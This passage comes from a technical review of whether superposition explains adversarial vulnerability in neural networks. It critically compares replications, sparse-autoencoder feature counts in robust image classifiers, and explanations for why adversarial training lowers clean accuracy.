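The replication team trained its networks for 20,000 steps, against 5,000 in the original, and attributes the greater robustness of its narrow networks to this. The largest gap is at three classes per dimension, where robust accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 31.0% in the original. The replication also used a stronger attack, which should have lowered its robust accuracy, so the longer training probably raised it by more than the 19-point gap. Networks that stop training early can have poorly spaced directions, which may explain some of the vulnerability of the original narrow networks.

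At width 5, robust accuracy was lower in the replication than in the original wherever classes outnumbered dimensions. The team attributes this to its attack, which started from five random positions and took larger steps. The original paper describes random starts, but the team found none in the released code. When the team ran that code unchanged, robust accuracy at width 5 rose from 95.0% to 97.0% as the number of classes per dimension went from one to two. This apparent benefit from crowding suggests that the original attack missed input changes that would have fooled the network.

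The differences matter most for the benefit of extra width. In the original results, the wider networks are 11, 28 and 22 points more robust than equally crowded narrow ones at two, three and four classes per dimension. In the replication, they are 9 points less robust at two, equal at three and 11 points more robust at four. So the claim that crowding hurts robustness replicated well, but the benefit of width at equal crowding replicated only for the most crowded networks.

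The calculation gives a reason to expect wider layers to help somewhat, but only under heavy crowding. When directions spread evenly, k/m fixes the sum of each direction's squared overlaps with the others, but an attacker needs only the nearest rival. A wider layer at the same ratio spreads that sum over more rivals, so the largest overlap can be smaller. At two classes per dimension, width does not change c, because antipodal pairs keep it at zero in a layer of any width. At four per dimension, eight directions in a plane have neighbours that overlap by 0.71, while twenty directions in five dimensions can all overlap by less than 0.5. The wider layers may have done worse at two classes per dimension because they have ten classes instead of four, so at the same density more classes are active at once and the strongest rival is closer to the top class.

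Correlated inputs also change the result at a fixed ratio. In the earlier draft, networks with six classes in two dimensions had 75.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 when classes were active independently. When neighbouring classes were often active together, robust accuracy was 45.6%, although clean accuracy was still 97.7%. If a rival class is often active at the same time, the correct class has a smaller lead for the attacker to overcome.

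### One class with a dimension to itself

Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to all the others during training. They then generated attacks between two of the remaining classes, and the attacks left the orthogonal class's inputs unchanged.

This follows from their formula for the best attack, which changes a class's inputs only if that class's direction overlaps with at least one of the two classes in the attack. The test confirms that gradient attacks find the interference the formula predicts. In the replication, which let the attack continue after the first wrong prediction, the cosine similarity between the attack and the formula was 1.00 at all three network sizes, slightly higher than in the original.

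Some of that agreement is unavoidable, however, because any change that fools a network this small must point partly in the same direction as the best attack. The replication team generated random changes and kept only those that fooled the network. Their similarity to the best attack was 0.64 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.43 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, so the agreement is more informative for the wider networks.

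The orthogonal class is not fully protected either. Suppose it is active and the other four classes form a square in two more dimensions. The attacker can still raise a rival's score by perturbing the input of the rival's antipodal partner. By the same kind of calculation, this takes an attack of length 0.58x, compared with 0.50x between neighbours in the square and 0.71x if every class had its own dimension. Giving one class its own dimension also crowds the others more. With 15 classes in five dimensions, for example, the other 14 would share four, raising their crowding from 3 to 3.5 classes per dimension.

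### A network that is easy to attack without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They support the claim that it isn't necessary with a different toy network, which adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network represents each number as sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, and these features are orthogonal. It is 100% accurate on its test data, yet a change of length 0.17 to the input for one number makes it get 0 + 0 wrong. The change mixes in small amounts of all the other numbers, which shifts the sines and cosines that the later layers use.

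They then retrained this network with certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the loss under any attack up to a given size. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 85% against attacks that could change each input entry by up to 0.005. Larger attacks still succeeded by disturbing the same frequencies. The task is unusual, and the attacked inputs are mixtures of numbers that never occur in the data. But the network had no superposition to remove, so the result is a counterexample to any claim that robustness can only come from less superposition.

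### Image classifiers with a narrow last step

To test whether the toy results extend to images, Stevinson and colleagues put the same kind of linear bottleneck just before the output of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so bottleneck widths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 give 5, 3.3, 2 and 1 classes per dimension. As the width increased from 2 to 10, clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack stayed between 11.5% and 13.8%.

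The widest networks did worse under attack relative to their clean accuracy. The narrowest network still correctly classified about 20 to 24% of the images it had got right before the attack, compared with about 13 to 15% for the widest.

The researchers use the image networks mainly as evidence about how attacks work. As the bottleneck narrows, the changes that fool the network increasingly match the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The researchers think this supports their explanation, and in their summary for general readers they suggest that robustness and capacity are in tension. They also caution that real networks have interference between unknown features in many layers. If so, a wide final bottleneck would remove the overlap between classes but not the interference in earlier layers.

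The accuracy figures suggest that reducing the overlap between class directions does not by itself make an image classifier robust. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the directions need not overlap at all, yet attacks still fooled the network on almost nine in ten images. The source of the vulnerability is mostly upstream of the bottleneck. It could be superposition among the hidden features there, or non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it changes only the last step.

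The earlier draft found a clearer benefit from width, using a different design. The researchers trained the vision transformer first, froze its weights and then trained only the bottleneck. The share of correctly classified images that survived an attack rose with width. At a budget of 0.01 per pixel (about 2.6/255), it rose from 61.7% at width 2 to 81.8% at width 10. At 0.05, it rose only from 4.9% to 10.5%. The narrow classifiers were also less accurate before any attack, at 54% against 81%, and probably had smaller margins even on the images they got right, which may explain some of the gain with width.

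Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* provides 80 vision transformers trained for an independent replication of the image experiments. The published results give only clean accuracy, so they don't test the finding of flat accuracy under attack. Twenty of the networks were trained adversarially with a budget of 2/255 per pixel, whereas the original experiments used no adversarial training.

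| Bottleneck width on CIFAR-10 | Classes per dimension | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 54.0% | 78.4% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 78.3% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 89.9% | 85.3% |

At full width, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, as it usually does. At width 2, it raised clean accuracy by 24 points. The tight bottleneck hurt robust networks much less than ordinary ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if robust networks always needed more room for each class. Second Look Research suggests that the ordinary networks underfit at this width and that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a network learn more general patterns, but presents this as an observation, not an established result. The budget is small, and without accuracy under attack it is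 unclear how robust the narrow networks became.

In the ordinary networks, the effect of crowding also depended strongly on width, so a ratio of classes to dimensions that is severe in a toy network can be mild in a wider one. At five classes per dimension, clean accuracy was 36 points lower than at full width on CIFAR-10 (10 classes, 2 dimensions), 2.4 points lower on CIFAR-100 (100 classes, 20 dimensions), and only 0.7 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, 40 dimensions). Ten directions in a plane can be spaced at most 36 degrees apart, which gives neighboring directions an overlap of 0.81, whereas even random directions in 20 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.22.

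## Feature counts in adversarially trained image networks

Stevinson and colleagues counted classes in a narrow last step but did not count the features in an image network's earlier layers. To estimate superposition in those layers, researchers train a second network to break a layer's activity into separate features, then compare the results for ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The two main studies of this kind seem to disagree. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in robust networks, as in their toy models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features, depending on the task and the network's width. Bereska and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. Whether it is evidence against that idea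 depends on how crowded the layers that gained features were.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The second network is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations x of a layer with m neurons, computes a longer list z of feature activations, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

E is a weight matrix and b is a bias. Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and these directions form the dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the layer has neurons, which leaves room for features in superposition.

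With so many directions, a great many combinations reproduce x equally well, so training has to favour combinations that use few features. One version adds a penalty on the total activation:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Another version, TopK, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. If the layer's activity is a sum of a few features at a time, the autoencoder should find those features. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, so each position gives one activation vector, and m is the number of channels.

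The method can miscount features, because a large dictionary can split one feature into several and a small one can merge several into one. Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak penalty the count kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary, while with a penalty of λ = 0.1 or more it levelled off. They therefore trust comparisons between networks analysed with the same settings more than any single count.

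### Robust networks are easier to reconstruct

Gorton and Lewis used public ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A budget of 5 is small for images of this size, because spreading it evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values changes each one by about 3/255.

Gorton and Lewis trained TopK sparse autoencoders, with k = 8, 16 and 32, on the output of each of the network's four stages. Each dictionary was eight times as large as the layer. Activations differed somewhat between networks, so they first standardised each network's activations with its own mean and standard deviation. At each k, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error, though the paper shows this only in a plot, without numbers.

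They expect superposition to raise the autoencoder's error for several reasons. A network with more features gives the autoencoder more to model, and more of those features will be active on any one image. When the feature directions are densely packed, the autoencoder will also sometimes mistake one feature for others or miss a weak one. They infer less superposition from the lower error and say they have no other hypothesis for what could have lowered it.

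The layer widths in the paper are also in doubt. Gorton and Lewis list 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions for the four stages, which are the widths of ResNet-50, a deeper network. A standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the text is wrong or the networks were not ResNet-18s. The comparison between budgets holds in both cases if all the networks had the same architecture, but the amount of crowding depends on the width. With 1,000 classes, the last stage has about 2 classes per dimension if it is 512 wide and about 0.5 if it is 2,048 wide.

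Gorton and Lewis also counted active features on attacked images. In the last stage, an average of 126 features were active on clean images, 128 on images altered by a single-step attack, and 351 on images altered by a multi-step attack. They suggest that stronger attacks exploit interference that builds up through the network. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activity, even if interference didn't produce it.

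### What else lowers the reconstruction error

The error also depends on how many dimensions the activity occupies, and a layer can use few or many dimensions without any superposition. Adversarial training can change this number a great deal. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) examined the 512-neuron last hidden layer of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Covering 95% of the variance in activity took 12 principal components (the uncorrelated directions along which activity varies most) in the ordinary network and 143 in the adversarially trained one.

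Suppose, for simplicity, that the variance is spread evenly over 12 orthogonal directions in one network and 143 in another. Neither has superposition, because both numbers are far below 512. A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 can reconstruct the first network's activity exactly, using one dictionary entry for the positive values of each direction and one for the negative values. In the second network, the same scheme leaves out 111 directions on every input. If the values follow a bell curve, it misses about 31% of the variance even when it keeps the 32 largest. A better dictionary would miss less, but it would still miss some.

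More superposition can also make a layer easier to reconstruct. In the toy autoencoders, superposition increases as features become sparser, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs sparse features more easily. A toy network trained on dense data holds 20 features in 20 dimensions, all active at once. At p = 0.1 and 2.5 features per dimension, it holds 50 features, with about five active at a time. An autoencoder with k = 8 could capture all five, but at most eight of the 20. Gorton and Lewis avoid most of this problem by comparing networks on the same images, but a robust network that kept mainly rare features would still be easy to reconstruct, however tightly it packed them.

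There are other ways to lower the error, and one of them, using fewer features, has appeared alongside better reconstruction in a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens of text, once normally and six times with attacks on its token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the most robust version with 2.65% less error than the normally trained one. On a task that requires choosing the name that completes a sentence, 1,196 dictionary features were active in the robust network and 1,612 in the normal one.

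Elimadi then measured the activations without a sparse autoencoder, by fitting how quickly the variance falls from each principal component to the next. The exponent of this decay was 0.92 in the ordinary network and 0.99 in the most robust one, so the robust network concentrates its activity in fewer directions. He uses this result to show that the simpler representation is not a by-product of sparse autoencoders. The result is a problem for Gorton and Lewis's inference, because concentrated activity is easier to reconstruct even if features overlap just as much.

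The decay exponent also followed robustness more closely than the reconstruction error did. Across Elimadi's seven networks, the exponent rose with every gain in robustness, while the error fell less regularly. Attacks raised the loss of two of the networks by almost the same amount, 0.494 and 0.495, but their reconstruction errors were 1.143 and 1.124. That gap is two-thirds of the full range of errors.

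It is harder to say whether robust image networks are simpler in the same way, because researchers have measured simplicity in different places. Several results concern the input. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) finds that robust networks rely more than ordinary ones on an image's low-rank structure and less on its fine, high-rank detail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. Across public CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, but even the best had dimensions far above that of natural images (about 150 compared with 24 on one estimate, and 250 compared with 10 on another).

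*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and finds that the robust ones have smaller and sparser input gradients, so fewer pixels noticeably affect the loss. This was true even at small budgets that left accuracy about the same.

Measurements of weights and activations lead to a different conclusion. *Truth or Backpropaganda* (2019) tested an earlier claim that adversarial training produces low-rank weight matrices and found that it did not hold for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Pushing the weights towards high rank during adversarial training gave better robust accuracy than pushing them towards low rank. The count by Ramesh and colleagues also rose. A network can therefore respond to fewer patterns in the image and still use more directions in a deep layer.

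Gorton and Lewis's result is consistent with less superposition, but other explanations could also fit. A useful control would be to train the same autoencoders on random data with the same covariance as each network's activations. Any advantage for the robust networks that also appeared on the random data would come from how variance is spread across dimensions, so only the rest of the advantage could be evidence about features.

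### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues ignore the error and look at how a sparse autoencoder's activity is divided among its features. For each dictionary feature, they add up its activation over all inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

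Two equally active features give F = 2. If one accounts for 90% of the activity and the other for 10%, F is 1.38, so rare or weak features add little to F. The paper measures superposition as F/m, where m is the number of neurons, and defines a layer as being in superposition only when F/m is above 1.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden activations of each of their 100 toy autoencoders. The measure's estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the toy weights. This is good evidence that the measure can recover relative amounts of superposition when features are independent and are directions. It is weaker evidence for image networks, whose features may not meet either condition.

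F can also change while the set of features stays the same. Suppose a layer has 100 features and ten of them account for 90% of the activity, with activity split equally within each group. F is then about 17. If all 100 became equally active, F would rise to 100, almost six times as large. An adversarially trained network that relied less on a few dominant features would therefore appear to have gained many features.

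The size of a layer's activations also affects the feature count. If the activations double, the squared error in the autoencoder's loss grows fourfold but the penalty only doubles. The penalty is then half as strong relative to the error, which lets the autoencoder use more features. Gorton and Lewis standardised their activations, but Bereska and colleagues describe no such step, so part of any change in F could reflect larger or smaller activations.

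### Networks that gain features and networks that lose them

Bereska and colleagues set out three hypotheses. The first, implied by a suggestion from Elhage and colleagues, is that adversarial training always reduces superposition. The alternatives are that harder tasks shift its effect towards fewer features, and that wider networks shift it towards more.

The tests used fully connected and convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with between two and ten classes. The single-layer networks had 8 to 512 hidden units if fully connected, or 8 to 64 filters if convolutional. The tests also included ResNet-18s of different widths trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used multi-step attacks, and each sparse autoencoder had a dictionary four times as large as its layer.

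| Networks | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | more, up to 2 times as many |
| Three classes | more at a budget of 0.1, fewer than at the start by 0.3 |
| Ten classes | fewer, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or 8 filters | fewer in every task |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | more, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | fewer, by up to 50% |
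| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, middle layers | about the same |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | more, up to 4 times as many |

The results contradict a universal reduction in the number of effective features and support both alternatives. Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes, which depend on how much the task demands relative to the network's capacity. When the task is simple or the network is wide (the abundance regime), adversarial training adds features that help with defence. When the task is hard or the network is narrow (the scarcity regime), the network prunes features, as Elhage and colleagues predicted.

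In the ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of features in the early layers and increased it in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the early layers process simple image statistics, which small perturbations easily disturb, while the deep layers process more meaningful content and can safely add features. Layer width is a simpler explanation. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels in its first stage and 512 in its last, so the layers that gained features are also the widest. In versions with a quarter of the width, the gain in the deep layers vanished.

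The scarcity regime may also include networks that failed to learn. Adversarial training requires extra capacity, and a network with eight hidden units has little to spare. If it failed to learn most of the task under a strong attack, its feature count would fall for reasons unrelated to interference. Clean and robust accuracy for each network would reveal such failures, but the paper reports only feature counts.

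### What the slopes measure

To test the hypotheses, Bereska and colleagues fitted a straight line to F against the attack budget ε for each network, and divided the line's slope by F at ε = 0. A normalised slope of 2 means that F grows by twice its starting value for each unit of ε. The MNIST budgets stop at 0.3, so F would be 60% higher at the largest budget than at ε = 0.

Read this way, the effects on the small networks are moderate. Each step up in task difficulty (from two classes to three, five and then ten) lowers the slope by 0.745, which at the largest budget is 22% of the starting count per step, or 67% from two classes to ten. Fashion-MNIST slopes are 1.467 lower than MNIST slopes, or 44% of the starting count at that budget, though the difference is only just significant (p = 0.047).

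A straight line also fits some of the data badly. With three classes, F first rises and then falls, so a single slope hides the rise. The fits pool counts from clean and attacked images, and the gap between these counts varied from negligible to large. A network's slope may therefore partly reflect how its features respond to attacks rather than how many it has.

The slopes for ResNet-18 are far larger, approaching 80 at double width. At a budget of 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean 25 times as many features, which is inconsistent with a maximum of about 4 times. The two figures would be consistent if the CIFAR-10 budgets were around 0.04, or 10/255 per pixel, which is close to the usual 8/255. The paper lists only budgets from 0 to 0.3, but its CIFAR-10 attacks take ten steps of 2/255, so they can move a pixel by at most 0.08.

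The slope for a whole network is an average over its layers, weighted by parameter count. In a standard ResNet-18, the last stage holds about 75% of the parameters and the stage before it about 19%. The first layer and first stage together hold little more than 1%. The early layers, which lost up to half of their features, therefore have almost no effect on the average, which mostly reflects the deep layers that gained features.

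The relationship between width and slope in ResNet-18 also rests on very few networks. Bereska and colleagues report that the slope rises by 31 for each unit of the natural logarithm of width, with a t-statistic of 15.7 on two degrees of freedom, so the fit uses only four widths. The reported R² of 0.929 doesn't match that t-statistic, which would normally imply an R² of 0.99. In an ordinary regression on four points, an R² of 0.929 gives a t-statistic of about 5 and a p-value of 0.04, not the reported 0.004. The weighting of the points by their uncertainty may account for the mismatch. The direction of the trend is believable, but four points are too few to establish its shape.

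Bereska and colleagues can't explain several patterns, including the rise and fall in F and the varying gap between clean and attacked images. Two-class networks also sometimes had fewer features than three-class ones, which goes against the trend with task difficulty. They don't know why the largest losses of features came in the first layer of the fully connected networks but the second layer of the convolutional ones, or why the convolutional networks gave clearer statistical results (p below 0.02, against about 0.09).

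### Whether the extra features are in superposition

An increase in F means more superposition only if the layer is already full. If F doubles from 50 to 100 in a layer with 512 neurons, every feature could still have its own direction. Bereska and colleagues report F after adversarial training only relative to its value at ε = 0, not F itself or F/m, so the published figures don't show directly which layers were full.

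However, F can't exceed the number of dictionary features, which is 4m. A layer whose F grew fourfold must therefore have started at or below m, so by the paper's own definition it had no superposition before adversarial training. It likely started lower still, because F reaches 4m only if every dictionary feature is equally active. If the robust layer reached F = 2m, for example, the ordinary one had F/m = 0.5.

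This bound covers only the largest gains. A layer whose F doubled could have started with any F up to 2m, so some of the small two-class networks might have been in superposition and still gained features. That would be a counterexample to the claim that robustness requires less superposition. It seems unlikely in the widest networks, because a 512-unit layer has far more dimensions than a two-class digit task seems to need.

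Ramesh and colleagues found that the number of principal components in the last layer of ResNet-18 rose from 12 to 143, little more than a quarter of the layer's 512 dimensions. Principal components can't reveal superposition, since there are never more of them than neurons, but these measurements suggest that a deep layer can spread out a great deal before it runs out of dimensions.

The starting number is so low because of neural collapse. Late in ordinary training, the last-layer activations for images of the same class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Ten such points span only nine dimensions, close to the 12 components that Ramesh and colleagues counted. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) finds that adversarial training also produces this arrangement, but with more variation within each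 class.

Collapse was much weaker under alternative robust training methods such as TRADES, which Ramesh and colleagues used, so 143 may overstate the spread under standard adversarial training. But F would grow from a small base under either method if the sparse autoencoder needs extra features to describe the variation within classes. Much of the growth in the deep layers would then come from weaker collapse, without any new interference.

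On this account, the two regimes fit the toy results better than Bereska and colleagues suggest. A toy autoencoder with 100 features and 20 dimensions is crowded from the start, so adversarial training can only reduce the crowding. Networks with ten classes and eight hidden units are also crowded, and they lost features, whereas networks with ten classes and 512 units have a nearly empty layer and gained features. The hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues concerns interference between features that share dimensions, so it does not apply to a layer with room to spare. Adversarial training would contradict it only if it raised F in a layer where F/m is already above 1.

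### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that their results may not conflict.

| | Gorton and Lewis | *Superposition as Lossy Compression* |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes |
| Attack budget | L2, up to 5 | per pixel, up to 0.3 on the small networks |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 times the layer width, mainly TopK | 4 times the layer width, penalty on total activation |
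| Measure | reconstruction error at a fixed number of active features | effective features F |
| Activations standardised | yes | not stated |
| Result | error falls with robustness | F falls or rises, depending on task and width |

The data are probably the most important difference. A network with 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions in its last stage has too few dimensions to give each class its own. Bereska and colleagues would count this as a hard task for a network of limited capacity, and they predict that adversarial training removes features in this scarcity regime. That agrees with Gorton and Lewis's interpretation, but the prediction is less clear if their networks really had the widths they list, because a last stage with 2,048 dimensions has room for every class.

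The regimes could also fit the opposite result. Bereska and colleagues rank tasks by their number of classes and networks by their width, but they have no common scale for the two, so they cannot predict where a given image network should switch from losing features to gaining them. That would require an estimate of how many features the task needs, which nobody has for images.

The attacks also differ. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a change with an L2 length of up to 1.7, spread over about 3,000 pixel values. Gorton and Lewis's largest L2 budget, 5, applies to fifty times as many values, so the average change per value is less than half as large, but the attacker can concentrate the change on a small patch. Networks trained against these attacks may have to protect different features, and neither study varied the type of budget while holding the data fixed.

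The two measures also do not have to move together. F measures how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary, not how well the dictionary reconstructs the layer. In a robust network, many moderately active features, each appearing in only a small share of the images, could replace a few dominant ones. F would then rise, while an autoencoder limited to 32 active features at a time could reconstruct each image better than before. Neither paper applied its measure to the other's networks, so it is unknown whether the deep layers that gained features on CIFAR-10 also became harder to reconstruct.

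## Does giving up features explain the loss of clean accuracy?

Elhage and colleagues, like Gorton and Lewis, suggest why robust classifiers make more mistakes on clean images, which counting features doesn't show. Superposition lets a network behave like a larger one whose features don't overlap. If robustness requires less superposition, a robust network would lose this extra capacity, represent fewer features and classify clean images less accurately.

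The toy autoencoder studies don't test whether representing fewer features lowers accuracy, since they have no class labels and don't report the clean loss. A classifier may give up a feature because the layer has no room for it or because an attacker can change it too easily. Both lower clean accuracy, but the superposition explanation requires the first, and only in that case would a wider layer bring the feature back.

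### The size of the loss

The table gives Bunzel's figures for the most robust public classifier on each of four benchmarks, under a standard set of four attacks. The last column averages the clean-accuracy gap over all the robust classifiers on that benchmark for which Bunzel could find an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and attack budget | Clean accuracy, most robust classifier | Robust accuracy, same classifier | Clean accuracy, best ordinary classifier | Average gap, same architecture |
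|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column may understate the loss. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in the first row trained on extra images, while the ordinary networks of the same architecture generally did not. The extra data therefore offsets some of the harm from adversarial training.

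Clean and robust accuracy had both improved a great deal by 2024, the date of the newest classifiers in the comparison. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, measured 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for standard adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 93.68% and 73.71% with a larger network and 500 million training images, most of them synthetic. So the networks of 2020 were well short of the best achievable combination, whatever causes the trade-off.

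### A conflict in the data itself

Clean and robust accuracy can conflict even without any limit on capacity. Tsipras and colleagues show this with an example that has one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak features that an attacker can reverse.

Out of 1,000 inputs, the strong feature is right on 950 and wrong on 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only ten mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 40 of those 50 inputs, which is at least 80% of the cases where the two kinds of evidence disagree.

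The attacker now reverses the weak features on all 1,000 inputs. On the 950 inputs where the strong feature is right, the strong and weak features disagree in the same way as before, and the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. Those answers are now wrong, so at most 190 are correct. On the other 50 inputs, all the features now favour the wrong label. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

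Tsipras and colleagues prove the general version. If q is the probability that the strong feature is right, and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × q / (1 − q)

With q = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, and at most 95% for one with 95% clean accuracy. This bound applies to every classifier, regardless of its width or how much data it is trained on. In this example, the most robust classifier gives up all 10,000 weak features, but it would do so even if it had a separate dimension for each.

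Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. They trained the classifiers without attacks, on sets of pixels chosen by how strongly each pixel correlates with the label. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These classifiers have no hidden layer and so no superposition.

It is less certain whether photographs resemble the example. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. A calculation supports this objection. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03, fully reversing them typically makes them favour the wrong label by odds of about 66 million to 1, while the strong feature favours the right one by only 19 to 1. Someone who knew exactly how the data arise would also choose the wrong label, so the attack has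 changed the evidence and not just fooled the classifier.

Small changes to a photograph rarely change its correct class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", partly because near-identical images from different classes are too rare to appear in the usual test sets. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images should therefore exist, but training may not find it.

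Some attacked images do change their apparent class. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 review the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best classifier. The reviewers judged 727 of these invalid, about 7% of the 10,000 test images, because the original class was no longer recognisable or the image seemed to show something else. The study is small, but it suggests that clean and robust accuracy conflict for a minority of images at this budget. Clean accuracy could suffer if training attacks also produce such images and the network has to learn them with their old labels.

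### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss to a shortage of training data. They show in theory, for linear regression, that a model with enough capacity and correct labels can still get worse on clean data when it also trains on perturbed inputs.

In their simplest example, the model has three weights and one training input, (0, 0, 1), which determines only the third weight. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to zero. If the true values of those two are 1 and 0, the model gets the first wrong and the second right.

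Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If typical inputs have an average squared size of 1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second, the clean error rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. Enough further data would determine both weights and remove the error.

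Raghunathan and colleagues tested the remedy on CIFAR-10 using robust self-training. In this method, an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a new network then trains adversarially on these and the original images. The table compares WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with and without 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
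| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The clean-accuracy gap falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both kinds of training use the extra images. The network's size and the attack budget stay the same, so a lack of dimensions does not explain the 3.3 points recovered. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training method gives higher clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training with the same architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet.

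The evidence on how the amount of training data affects the gap in clean accuracy isn't entirely consistent. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. But in the experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training helped clean accuracy only when data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. Raghunathan and colleagues also describe a concurrent theoretical result in which, for weak attacks, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. The two findings could fit this pattern if the handwritten digits are in the first phase and CIFAR-10 is in the second, but this is a guess.

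Other work explains why robustness would need more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies inputs that consist of a fixed pattern of d numbers, multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus random noise. One training example can be enough for good clean accuracy, because the noise mostly cancels out when the classifier sums over many entries. An attacker who changes every entry by ε exploits the noise the classifier copied from its training example. Averaging N examples shrinks this noise by a factor of √N. If the pattern's entries have size 1 and the noise is about as large as it can be while one example still gives good clean accuracy, a rough calculation shows that robustness needs N ≈ ε²√d examples. For ε = 0.5 and d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR image, that is around ten examples instead of one.

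The shortage can be far worse, and it can affect clean accuracy too. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a task in which one very small input always has the same sign as the label. The other inputs are each +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. For 50,000 training examples, they use 22 of these larger inputs, which have about 4.2 million combinations. An ordinary classifier uses the small input and is always right. A robust classifier must ignore it, and the training set covers only about 1% of the combinations, so its accuracy is little better than chance, even on clean data.

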